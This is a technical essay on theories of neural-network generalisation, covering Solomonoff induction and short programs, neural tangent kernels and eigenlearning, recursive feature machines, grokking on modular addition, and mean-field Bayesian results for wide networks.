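The constants in these formulas are large. Seven statements and seven variables give L³V² = 16,807. Even if the remaining constant is 1, when products reach N² and N is a million, getting the error down to 1% would take about 46 million examples, far more than there are numbers to test. For numbers of 100 digits, getting it down to 0.1% would take about 8 billion examples, a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Chatterjee and Sudijono also cover corrupted labels. If a share ρ of the labels is corrupted, the error is on the order of ρ plus a term that shrinks as 1/n.

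The theorem covers the case where someone finds the shortest network. Gradient descent does not search for that network directly, so the theorem explains the success of ordinary training only if some other feature of training favours short descriptions.

### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay is a possible candidate for that feature. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and gain working memory at each step, which lets them run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ. Let ‖θ‖² be the sum of the squared weights, the quantity that standard weight decay penalises. Among all such networks that compute a function f, Musat proves that the smallest value of ‖θ‖²/δ² approaches

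K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) grows, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1.

Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to ‖θ‖²/δ², so a small total means few nonzero weights. A program can describe a network with k nonzero weights by listing their positions, which takes about log₂ k bits each, and their values, which takes far fewer. Its length is therefore about k log₂ k bits. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries of a large matrix, and use a small additional circuit to read the pattern and run the program. Both directions give the same leading term, k log₂ k, for the program's length.

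For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights. The matrix in Musat's proof would need about 375,000 at that size, so the two counts agree only for much longer programs.

A network with small weights thus has a short description, and Musat derives a bound on its error that does not depend on the network's size. But the equivalence requires a looped architecture and concerns the best possible network, and Musat does not analyse whether training finds that network. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues generalised almost as well without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the main reason it generalised. Musat notes that other features of training, such as early stopping and the randomness of SGD, can also keep weights small.

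In Musat's setting, random starting weights do not favour short programs if they are drawn independently and the network grows without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small total weight goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. Musat calls these results partial and contrasts them with the positive findings of Mingard and colleagues for networks without loops.

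### Algorithms inside trained networks

Furman's post, *Deep learning as program synthesis*, looks at what training produces. The best-understood case is a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113 from about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gets every training pair right but does no better than chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps.

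Around the time of the jump, a regular structure appears in the weights. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, using sines and cosines, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then scores every possible answer by how closely its angle matches the sum. Researchers confirmed the role of each part by removing it. A table of the training answers would take about 26,000 bits, far more than a short rule for addition. Musat's result gives one reason weight decay might favour the rule.

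Furman finds similar structure in a large image network, InceptionV1. One of its units responds to dog heads and receives strong input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also reuses its edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings. Furman takes this composition from reusable parts as a sign that training finds programs.

These cases show that gradient descent can find an algorithm where a lookup table would fit the training data equally well. Furman acknowledges that they do not show that this always happens, or that training consistently prefers simplicity. The network's algorithm is also not the shortest one in an ordinary programming language, where `(a + b) % 113` is enough. If training did find a short program, it was short in terms of the operations that the network performs easily, and a theory would have to specify those operations.

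### An ideal that no computer can run

No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, however much computing time it has, because no program can decide in general whether another will ever produce more output. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than guessing. A simple program can generate this sequence by running a copy of the predictor at each step and outputting a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half.

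Every network that runs on a computer is computable, so each has such a blind spot. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that no elegant computable theory can predict all computable sequences, even if we consider only those up to a moderate Kolmogorov complexity and allow unlimited data and time.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the ideal describes learning in the limit of unlimited computation. One can approximate it by running all programs in parallel and giving those that start with any particular n bits a 2^(−n) share of the time. This competes with every predictor that is both short and fast, but the slowdown grows exponentially with the predictor's length, reaching a factor of about a trillion for a 40-bit predictor.

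Sterkenburg has a sharper objection to calling networks approximations of Solomonoff induction. For any computable learning method, we can choose a universal computer and a time limit so that the computer runs only that method within the limit. Every computable method then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, even one that always predicts 0. Calling networks approximations is therefore informative only if we also specify the universal computer and what counts as close.

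### Short in which language?

The learner's prediction in the three-program example depends heavily on the language. Suppose a different language encodes "print eight zeros, then 1 forever" in 3 bits and "print 0 forever" in 10 bits. After eight zeros, the learner expects a 1 with 99.2% probability. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses a similar example to argue that the theory gives no reason to expect another zero.

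Defenders often reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, and Neth grants that the predictions of any two versions almost surely converge. But this convergence is not guaranteed for computable approximations. Each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations can exclude different sequences. Neth shows that two of them may therefore disagree forever, and that further evidence can even increase their disagreement. A defender who relies on approximations therefore cannot also appeal to convergence.

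Ebtekar and colleagues would put all available languages into the background information q. A program can then switch to a more suitable language with a short instruction. This works well for a person or an AI system with known resources. For a network with random starting weights, they suggest q might contain common computing primitives. This leaves open which primitives suit which architecture. For a pretrained network, they suggest q may include the training data or the weights. If q contains the weights, M^q can run the network, so it must predict about as well as the network. Such a q can help explain what the network learns next, but not why its pretraining succeeded.

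The same difficulty affects the preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured. Sterkenburg considers their finding interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use in treating a preference based on one compression method as a stand-in for a universal one. Researchers still need to find out which data the preference suits.

### What the class predicts about particular networks

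Even with the language settled, the class of all programs does not meet the requirement to fail where the networks fail. If one-way functions exist, no efficiently trained network can learn the cryptographic function f_k without information about its 128-bit key k. But a program that lists the labels of f_k in the order of the inputs needs only the key and a fixed amount of code, so Solomonoff induction makes at most 128 + c mistakes, where c is the length of that code in bits.

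The class of short programs also does not distinguish between architectures. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the small Inception network was far more accurate on new images than the fully connected networks, although all of them fitted the same training data perfectly. The ideal learner is the same for all of them, so it cannot explain the difference.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to use M^q as a baseline and to study how real systems deviate from it. This is reasonable, but a theory of the deviations would have to supply most of what is needed to match M^q to real systems, including the effects of architecture, starting weights and computing time. They mention research on the trade-off between time and data but do not analyse it.

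### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues question whether a preference for simple functions explains generalisation. The classical theorems are about small classes, whereas in newer explanations, training picks the simplest function among the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking an individual function's simplicity to generalisation. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

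The theorem on shortest networks proves that the shortest network generalises, but it assumes that a short program generated the labels, and the proof uses only the fact that few networks have short descriptions. The same proof would work for any other code fixed in advance that gives the true function a short description, even if that function looked strange to us. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about bounds based on the size of the weights, which use the size to pick out a class and then prove something about every function in it. Both kinds of result depend on having a small class that contains a good function.

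The objection shows that a preference for short programs explains networks' success only together with a reason why short programs, in the relevant language, suit the data. It does not refute the bounds or rule out that networks have this preference. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible reasons. One is that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Another is that the way people collect and organise data leaves simple patterns in them. The last is that particular domains have particular kinds of structure. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward, for instance, argue that natural images have characteristic correlations that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this last approach something of a retreat, because it replaces a general principle of simplicity with the question of which preferences suit which domains.

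## Which networks behave like kernel methods?

Infinitely wide networks were the first broad family that theorists proved to match a simple model class exactly. Under the standard scaling of the weights, training one amounts to kernel regression, an older method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The match is exact only at infinite width. Networks of ordinary width behave much like kernel regression on some problems, but on others they learn from much less data than it needs.

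### Why a very wide network becomes linear

Let f(w, x) be the network's output on input x with weights w, and let w₀ be the starting weights. If training changes the weights only slightly, a first-order expansion gives

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The vector ∇f(w₀, x) lists how quickly the output on x changes with each weight. It may depend on x in a complicated way, but it does not change during training. The approximate network is therefore linear in its weights.

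Suppose SGD takes one step on a training example x′ where the output is too low by r. With squared error as the loss, the step changes the weights by ηr∇f(w₀, x′), where η is the learning rate. The output on any other input x then changes by ηrK(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′).

This K is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights push both outputs in the same direction, so that correcting the answer on x′ also moves the answer on x. If the network starts with output 0 and trains until it fits all n labels, its prediction is

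f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

Here y lists the training labels, k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, and the matrix K holds the similarities among the training inputs. A ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, adds a number δ to each diagonal entry of K.

The wider the network, the less each weight has to change. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, starting weights of about size 1, and an output divided by √m, the slope of the output with respect to each weight is about 1/√m. If every weight moves by 1/√m in the right direction, each changes the output by about 1/m, and together they change it by about 1. With 10,000 units, each weight has to move by only about 1% of its size, so the hidden units and K barely change.

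Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved this for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. As the width goes to infinity, K approaches a limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, and it stays constant during training. The lower layers still contribute to learning, because a vast number of tiny changes add up. (Mean-field scaling, by contrast, lets the hidden layers change substantially even at infinite width.)

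The Bayesian version uses a slightly different kernel. Before training, the outputs of an infinitely wide random network on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Bayesian updating on the training labels then gives an average prediction of the same form as above, where the kernel is the covariance of these outputs. In both versions, the labels do not affect the kernel.

### Which patterns a kernel learns first

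Every kernel has a set of basic patterns, called eigenfunctions. If φᵢ is one of them, averaging K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over random inputs x′ gives λᵢφᵢ(x), where λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern has a large eigenvalue if it gives similar values to inputs the kernel treats as similar. Any target function is a weighted sum of these patterns.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, measure how well kernel regression learns each pattern. They use the pattern itself as the target and average the product of target and prediction over random inputs. The result, which they call learnability, is 0 if the learner has learned nothing of the pattern and 1 if it has learned all of it. With n examples, the learnability of pattern i is approximately

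Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the positive number that solves

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.

Without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities add up to exactly n. Simon and colleagues prove this conservation law, which means that a kernel can learn some patterns better only by learning others worse. The formula for each Lᵢ is less certain because its derivation assumes that the kernel's features behave like independent Gaussian variables. Experiments support this assumption, but it is not always true.

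Suppose 10 patterns have eigenvalue 1, another 1,000 have eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 100 examples and no ridge penalty. Then κ has to satisfy

10/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.001 + κ) = 100,

which gives κ ≈ 0.0101. Kernel regression learns each of the 10 strong patterns to 0.99 and each of the 1,000 weak ones to 0.09. The strong patterns take up 9.9 of the 100 units of learnability, and the weak ones share the other 90.1. With 500 examples, the weak patterns still reach only 0.49.

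The learnabilities also determine the test error. If the labels contain no noise and the target has weight vᵢ on pattern i, the mean squared error is

n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) · Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ².

In the example, the first factor is 1.22. The error is about 0.0001 if the target is a strong pattern and 1.01 if it is a weak one. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so for a weak pattern, training on 100 examples gives a slightly larger error than not training at all. This happens because kernel regression overfits, attributing part of the labels to strong patterns that are not in the target.

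### Predictions for trained networks

Simon and colleagues compared these formulas with trained networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units. The targets were patterns on a circle, a sphere and strings of bits, and two-category tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predicted learnabilities and test errors agreed closely with the measured ones. On 8-bit inputs, the predictions remained informative for networks only 50 units wide. In *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021), Simon says that infinite-width results usually start to apply at widths in the hundreds.

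The ridge term also helps explain why an ordinary image network trained for a fixed number of steps does about equally well whatever the size of its training set, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it. In kernel regression, stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty, which keeps κ from falling below δ/n. When training is short, this limit matters more than the amount of data. Simon and colleagues found very similar curves for a ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 and for kernel regression on MNIST.

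The theory covers only squared error, and the networks fitted it less well at higher learning rates. The formulas also need a detailed description of the task before they can explain why the error falls as it does. For the image tasks, Simon and colleagues had to estimate the eigenvalues and the target's weights from about 10,000 labelled examples.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, reduced this requirement. For kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, they approximate the patterns with polynomials and compute the eigenvalues from the variance of the data in each direction. If the variance is 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the patterns built on x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² have eigenvalues in the ratio 0.25 to 0.05 to 0.01. They still need the target's polynomial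 decomposition, but not the kernel matrix. They proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and used it to predict kernel learning curves on real image datasets, including ImageNet. They also trained fully connected networks whose hidden layers changed, so that the networks no longer matched the kernel exactly, and these still learned the polynomials in the predicted order.

### A problem that no practical kernel can learn

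*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, by Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), describes a problem that a network learns perfectly in one gradient step, while every kernel of polynomial size does little better than always answering 0. Each input has n bits, and its label is the parity of k unknown ones, with bits and labels written as +1 or −1. Most inputs are uniformly random, but in a small share of them each bit is +1 with probability 3/4. These biased inputs make the label slightly correlated with every bit, four times as strongly for the k bits that determine it as for the rest.

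The network initially computes a linear function with all weights zero. One step of gradient descent raises the weights of the relevant bits to about 4/n and the others to about 1/n. A fixed part of the network then outputs the parity of all bits with a weight of at least 3/n, so the error is zero.

The tangent kernel at the starting weights can express only the linear function. Its loss is at least 1/2 − α/2, so it improves on always answering 0, which has a loss of 1/2, by at most α/2, and α can be as small as we like. Another kernel would not help much, because we have to choose it before we know which bits are relevant. With 128 bits, there are about 95 billion possible sets of 7 relevant ones, far too many for a kernel with a few million features to cover.

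Malach and colleagues built this network for the purpose and left most of its weights untrained. But they also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units on the 128-bit version of the problem. It learned the parity whenever some of the inputs were biased, although no kernel with as many features as the network's tangent kernel could achieve a loss much below 1/2.

They also proved that if the network starts with output 0 and gradient descent succeeds despite errors of size τ in the gradient, the tangent kernel must do better than always answering 0. Its loss must be lower by at least τ²/(2C²), where C limits the size of the network's outputs and gradients. The first gradient has to be at least τ, since otherwise the errors could cancel it and training might never start. A small step along that gradient improves the network's linear approximation as well as the network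 itself. In such cases, training increases a small advantage that the kernel already has. If the network starts with other outputs, even this advantage can disappear.

### Slower learning on real images

Andrea Montanari of Stanford University told Communications of the ACM that it is very easy to find examples where networks work well and no kernel does. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, countered that proving networks can compute something does not show that they do so in practice. Measurements on image data are therefore useful alongside the proofs.

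Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificially generated images similar to CIFAR-10. They compared it with its own tangent kernel, both at the network's actual width and in the infinite limit. In each case the test error fell roughly as 1/n^β. The exponents imply the following:

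| Learner | β | Error remaining after a tenfold increase in data | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 49% | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 61% | about 26 times |
| Kernel at the actual width | 0.185 | 65% | about 42 times |

The network kept its advantage over the infinite-width kernel when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate within the usual range, used full gradient descent or trained without early stopping. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide both had exponents of about 0.28. With a fixed training set of 4,000 images, widening the network lowered its error at first, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

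A likely reason is that the equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, whereas in practice the width is usually much smaller. Vyas and colleagues also found that the tangent kernel kept improving through most of training, which could not happen if the kernel were fixed. They do not claim that this happens for every dataset and architecture. They also did not compare the network with kernels other than its own, so a better kernel might have matched its performance.

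### Kernels that learn their own features

The best reply on behalf of kernels is to let the measure of similarity change in response to the labels. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the recursive feature machine, which repeats two steps:

1. Fit kernel regression with a similarity that depends on the distance √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) between inputs x and z. At the start, M is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
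2. Compute the gradient of the fitted function with respect to the input at each training point, multiply each gradient by its own transpose, and use the average of these matrices as the new M.

If the fitted function is 3x₁, every gradient is (3, 0), so M has a 9 in the entry for x₁ and zeros elsewhere. Inputs that differ only in x₂ then count as identical. The procedure imitates a regularity in trained networks. For a layer with weight matrix W, the product WᵀW is close to proportional to an average of the same kind as M. On 121 classification tasks with tabular data, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

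Recursive feature machines reproduce some behaviour that many researchers had considered special to networks, such as sudden, late success on modular arithmetic. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) applies the procedure to arithmetic modulo 61. The kernel fitted the training data perfectly in every round, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. M developed the same striped structure as the first layer of a trained network, and Mallinar and colleagues prove in a special case that a kernel with such features carries out the algorithm that networks learn for this task. An ordinary fixed kernel also generalised when they first transformed the inputs using a random matrix with this striped structure. On this task, generalisation therefore depended on having the right features, which could be learned without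 gradient descent.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, report that the machines also learn parities of 4 out of 50 bits from 50,000 examples. There are 230,300 such parities, and any fixed kernel that depends only on lengths and angles gives all of them the same eigenvalue. By the conservation law, such a kernel can learn each one to at most 50,000/230,300, or 0.22, from the same number of examples. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) lists further successes, such as reconstructing low-rank matrices, but modifies the method to close a remaining gap with networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

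The machines can also fail when trained on almost all the data. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) reports that they can learn addition modulo 61 from a random half of all pairs. But when they were trained on every pair except those that add a number to itself, which is 98% of the data, their accuracy on the missing pairs was 0%. Removing one random training pair raised accuracy to 98% with the Gaussian kernel. The original training set was symmetric, because it contained (b, a) whenever it contained (a, b), and the removal broke that symmetry. Removing both (a, b) and (b, a) kept the symmetry and did not help. If the machines match networks, networks should fail on the same symmetric data.

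The rule for updating M is also an approximation. Once a network has finished training with weight decay, the gradient of the penalty exactly cancels the gradient of the loss in each layer. Boix-Adsera and colleagues use this to derive a formula for WᵀW, and construct cases where the average of gradients is almost unrelated to WᵀW. On tabular data, kernels that use the exact formula do about as well as those that use the original rule, so that rule seems to be a good approximation in many ordinary cases.

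### An exact match for a narrow family

For infinitely wide networks with the standard scaling, kernel regression meets all four requirements for a match. It makes the same predictions as the networks, so it learns what they learn and fails where they fail. For example, both need exponentially many examples to learn the parity of all input bits. The class also has low complexity. As Malach and colleagues note, functions with kernel norm at most B can be learned to within an error of ε from about B²/ε² examples. Finally, the architecture and starting variance determine the kernel, independently of the labels.

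For networks of practical width, the requirement about failures is the main problem, because these networks learn problems on which fixed kernels fail. The difference on the dog and horse images is milder. If both power laws continue, a kernel needs about 760 times as much data to match the improvement that the network gets from 100 times as much. That is a large practical disadvantage, but one task with inputs of a fixed size is not enough to tell whether the gap grows polynomially or exponentially with input size.

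Recursive feature machines come closer to what networks learn, but they give up much of the simplicity. Their kernel depends on the labels, so nobody can use a fixed list of eigenvalues to predict how many examples they will need. They also learn only features of the input, which correspond to a network's first layer. On the 121 tabular datasets, they averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the infinite-width tangent kernel and 79.4% for neural networks, but higher accuracy doesn't mean they behave like networks.

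Even when infinitely wide networks match kernel methods exactly, kernel theory explains their generalisation with a separate model class for each architecture. A convolutional network has a different tangent kernel from a fully connected one, and Jacot told Communications of the ACM that building convolutional structure into a kernel greatly improves its performance.

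## Which class matches wide networks that learn their own features?

Whether a very wide network behaves like a kernel method depends on how small its output weights are relative to its width. Under mean-field scaling, the hidden layers keep learning features however wide the network is. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that, under Bayesian learning, these networks match a much larger class than kernel methods do, the functions that some fairly small network can compute. Their proof does not cover SGD.

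### How the scaling keeps hidden layers learning

In a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, the output is the sum of the neurons' signals, each multiplied by an output weight. The standard scaling draws output weights with a typical size of 1/√N, while mean-field scaling uses 1/N. For 10,000 neurons, that is 0.01 versus 0.0001.

In Bayesian learning, the distribution of the weights before training, called the prior, acts as a weight penalty. If the prior for an output weight a is Gaussian with variance v, the penalty is a²/(2v), so a narrower prior regularises more strongly. Suppose that all N neurons output 1 for some input, and that the network should also output 1. Setting every output weight to 1/N achieves this with the smallest total penalty. That penalty is 1/2 at any width under the standard scaling, where v = 1/N. It rises to N/2 under mean-field scaling, where v = 1/N², which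 gives 5,000 for 10,000 neurons.

The network can also fit the data by changing its hidden neurons so that their signals suit the task better. Moving one incoming weight of every neuron by one standard deviation adds a penalty of N/2 under either scaling. With the standard scaling, this never lowers the total penalty in a very wide network, because the output weights can fit the data with a penalty that does not grow with N. The hidden layer therefore stays as it was, which gives the fixed-kernel limit. With mean-field scaling, both penalties grow in proportion to N, so changing the hidden neurons lowers the total if it reduces the penalty on the output weights by more than it adds.

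(Physicists also use "mean field" more broadly. Goring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, describe a theory that reduces to kernel regression at infinite width and predicts feature learning only at finite width.)

### Neurons with jobs

An infinitely wide network has no finite list of weights to study, so the theory describes the distribution of its neurons instead. To simplify, we can imagine that each neuron has a "job", such as detecting whether two particular bits differ. The weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is then random, with a distribution that depends only on their jobs. Once we know the jobs, the neurons are independent of one another.

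Neurons can still work together. A network that computes a circuit could have one job for each gate, with thousands of neurons doing each job. The training data determine which jobs exist and how common they are. The jobs have to be consistent with one another, because each neuron adjusts to the combined output of all the others.

Dmitry and Lauren tested this consistency in *Mean field sequence*. They trained a wide two-layer network on a function of two variables and then held it fixed as a background. They then trained 2,048 new neurons against this background, each independently of the others. Together, the new neurons had the same clover-shaped distribution of weights as the original network and nearly the same loss. When the background came from a network closer to the kernel limit, the new neurons did not reproduce the background.

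### The theorem

The theorem is about targets y that assign a number between −1 and 1 to every string of d bits. A Boolean target uses only −1 and 1. The error of a network f is the mean squared error over all 2^d strings, each equally likely:

L = E_x [ (f(x) − y(x))² ].

Let L̂ be the same average over the training examples. The learner draws its weights θ at random, with a probability density proportional to

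prior(θ) · e^(−NβL̂(θ)).

This distribution is the Gibbs posterior. The number β sets how heavily training errors count, and the factor N makes the loss grow with width at the same rate as the weight penalties.

Fix the number of layers, and take one target for each d. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that the following statements are equivalent, where "polynomial" means polynomial in d and "vanishing" means tending to zero as d grows:

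1. At infinite width, the posterior has vanishing expected error after polynomially many random examples.
2. The same is true at some polynomial width.
3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with vanishing error.

They connect the three statements through a quantity s that they call reduced entropy. Under the prior, the probability that a network of N neurons has error at most ε falls roughly as e^(−Ns). If s = 3, the probability is about e^(−300) for 100 neurons and e^(−3,000) for 1,000, so each neuron contributes a factor of about e^(−3) in both cases. The three statements hold if and only if s grows at most polynomially with d.

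The earlier result for guess-and-check training is not enough to prove this. It requires a number of examples proportional to ln(1/p), where p is the probability that random weights compute the target. Here ln(1/p) is about Ns, which grows without limit as the network gets wider. The proof therefore has to show that a very wide network's solution is equivalent to a small one.

### Cloning and sampling neurons

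Vaintrob and Hänni turn a small network into a wide one by cloning its neurons. They replace each of the W neurons in a layer with m copies and divide the signal on each connection by m, which leaves the output unchanged. The copies need not be exact. With d input bits, each wide neuron has to match only about d + W + 1 numbers, such as its total weight from each group of copies, and its other weights can stay random. For d = 30 and W = 20, that is about 51 numbers per neuron, however wide the network is. The reduced entropy is therefore polynomial in W and d.

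A small network can approximate a wide one by using a sample of its neurons. With one hidden layer, the wide network's output is an average over the distribution of neurons, which a sample estimates well. Suppose each neuron contributes between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 5,200 sampled neurons are enough to match the infinitely wide network to within 0.1 on all billion or so 30-bit inputs at once, with 99% probability. The sample size needed grows only in proportion to the number of input bits, d, even though each extra bit doubles the number of possible inputs.

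Deeper networks are harder, because errors in one layer affect the next and the data could have changed the neurons slightly in a vast number of directions. Vaintrob and Hänni divide these directions into a few "active" ones, where the data matter, and many "lazy" ones. They keep the active parts of the sampled neurons, redraw the lazy parts from the prior, and prove that this barely changes the output on any input.

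The small network belongs to a class whose size does not depend on the training data, so by the usual counting argument its training error is close to its true error. The wide network agrees with the small one on every input, so its training error is also close to its true error. This last step fails for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, because removing the memorised noise gives a simpler function that disagrees with the original on some inputs.

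The last step is to show that a small network can match whatever the wide network learns. A network with about n neurons can memorise any n examples, and cloning it shows that the negative log of the prior probability of fitting the sample is at most polynomial per neuron. The posterior therefore cannot be too far from the prior. If the posterior puts most of its probability on accurate networks, the prior must give them a probability of at least e^(−Ns) for some polynomial s, and sampling then produces a small network.

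### How far the match extends

The theorem requires a bounded activation function, such as a sigmoid, which helps prevent a small group of neurons from contributing so much of the output that a sample of neurons would miss it. ReLU is unbounded, so the theorem does not directly cover most modern networks. This restriction is probably minor, because for any given network with bounded inputs, capping ReLU at a high enough value leaves the output unchanged.

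The assumption of uniformly random bits is a more serious limitation. Photographs and sentences make up a tiny, highly structured share of all possible bit strings. A function can be easy to compute on that share and hard on the rest. In that case, the theorem gives no guarantee for photographs or sentences.

Depth has to stay fixed as d grows, and the exponents in the bounds increase with depth. Suppose, for illustration, that the required width were d^(2L) for L layers of weights. With d = 30 bits, two layers would need a width of 810,000, and ten layers about 3.5 × 10^29. The match is therefore informative for shallow networks but almost uninformative for networks with dozens of layers. This is one reason Vaintrob and Hänni decline to state their result as a theorem about circuits, although a small network is roughly a small circuit. They also leave widths between polynomial and infinite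 to a companion paper.

The largest gap is between Bayesian sampling and SGD. A shallow network of moderate width can compute the parity of any chosen bits, so the theorem implies that the Bayesian network learns all parities from polynomially many examples. In the discussion under *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, the researchers behind the theorem say that this includes the parity of 1,000 bits, but that gradient descent would not learn it. The class therefore shares the failures of Bayesian networks but not those of ordinary networks trained with SGD.

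### Addition on a circle

A network trained by gradient descent can still find the same solution as a Bayesian one, and modular addition is the best-studied example. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave its name to the delayed jump in test accuracy on such tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the circular algorithm that the transformer described earlier uses for addition modulo 113. With w = 2πk/113 for some frequency k, each number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa). The network combines the points for a and b using cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching rule for the sine, then scores each possible answer c as cos w(a+b−c).

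With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9985, so a little noise would erase the lead. A second frequency helps because answers that are close together on one circle can be far apart on another. Adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 40 increases the smallest lead from 0.0015 to 0.089.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network learns this algorithm gradually. It first memorises the training pairs, then builds the circular structure while test accuracy hardly changes. Test accuracy jumps in the last phase, when the network removes the memorised answers.

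In two-layer networks, one can see what each neuron contributes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's weights settled into a cosine wave with a single frequency and a phase φ, and its output weights had the phase 2φ. Suppose a neuron adds cos(wa+φ) and cos(wb+φ), squares the total, and passes the result to answer c with weight cos(wc+2φ). If we average over neurons with evenly spread phases, every term containing φ cancels, leaving

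½ cos w(a+b−c) + ¼ cos w(2a−c) + ¼ cos w(2b−c).

For two different numbers a and b, summing this over all 11 frequencies gives the correct answer a score of 5.25. The wrong answers 2a and 2b get about 2.4 each, and all others get −0.5. The output depends on how the neurons' frequencies and phases are distributed, so adding more neurons with the same distribution doesn't change it.

### The same problem in the two limits

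Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived such jobs from a Bayesian mean-field theory. The symmetries of modular addition let them treat each frequency separately. Let Φ be the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights, taken to be equal for the two inputs. The negative log probability of that strength is then, up to a constant,

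P · (Φ − ua²Φ² + γΦ³/3).

Here P is the modulus, a is the share of the target the network has not yet learned, and γ is the strength of an extra weight penalty. The number u increases as the assumed noise in the labels decreases. The first term penalises large weights, and the second favours neurons that reduce the remaining error.

When ua² is small, the minimum is at Φ = 0, and the weights fluctuate randomly as in the kernel limit. When ua² reaches 2√(γ/3), a second minimum at a large Φ becomes equally deep, and some neurons switch to cosine weights. This reduces a, which makes further switching less favourable, so for a while both kinds of neuron coexist. In a numerical solution for P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the share of neurons that have not switched falls from 1 to 0.7 during this mixed phase. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, as when water vapour condenses into droplets.

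The published evidence is weaker than Dmitry and Lauren suggest when they call this a complete explanation of the modular addition network, with very precise experimental support. Rubin and colleagues made their detailed comparison with 200 trained networks on a different problem, learning a cubic polynomial. For modular addition, they solved the theory's equations and noted that the weights agree with a cosine solution found by Gromov. They trained on every pair, so there were no unseen pairs to test, and they chose the extra penalty partly to make the mathematics tractable. They report that similar feature learning occurs with limited data. Their network also uses a square activation function, which the theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni excludes, so their result is separate evidence and not an application of that theorem.

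The evidence about the kernel limit is firmer. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) study a network that receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Renaming the symbols makes no difference to a network with random starting weights, or to its tangent kernel. The kernel therefore learns the true addition table no better than any scrambled version of it. They prove that unless such a kernel trains on at least a constant fraction of all p² pairs, its mean squared error is at least half that of always answering 0.

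The conservation law for kernel regression implies that the kernel learns little beyond the training pairs. The target combines patterns from a set of 112² = 12,544 that all have the same eigenvalue. With 3,830 training pairs, the kernel can therefore learn each pattern to at most 0.31 on average. Memorising the training pairs, which make up 30% of the table, accounts for 0.30 of that.

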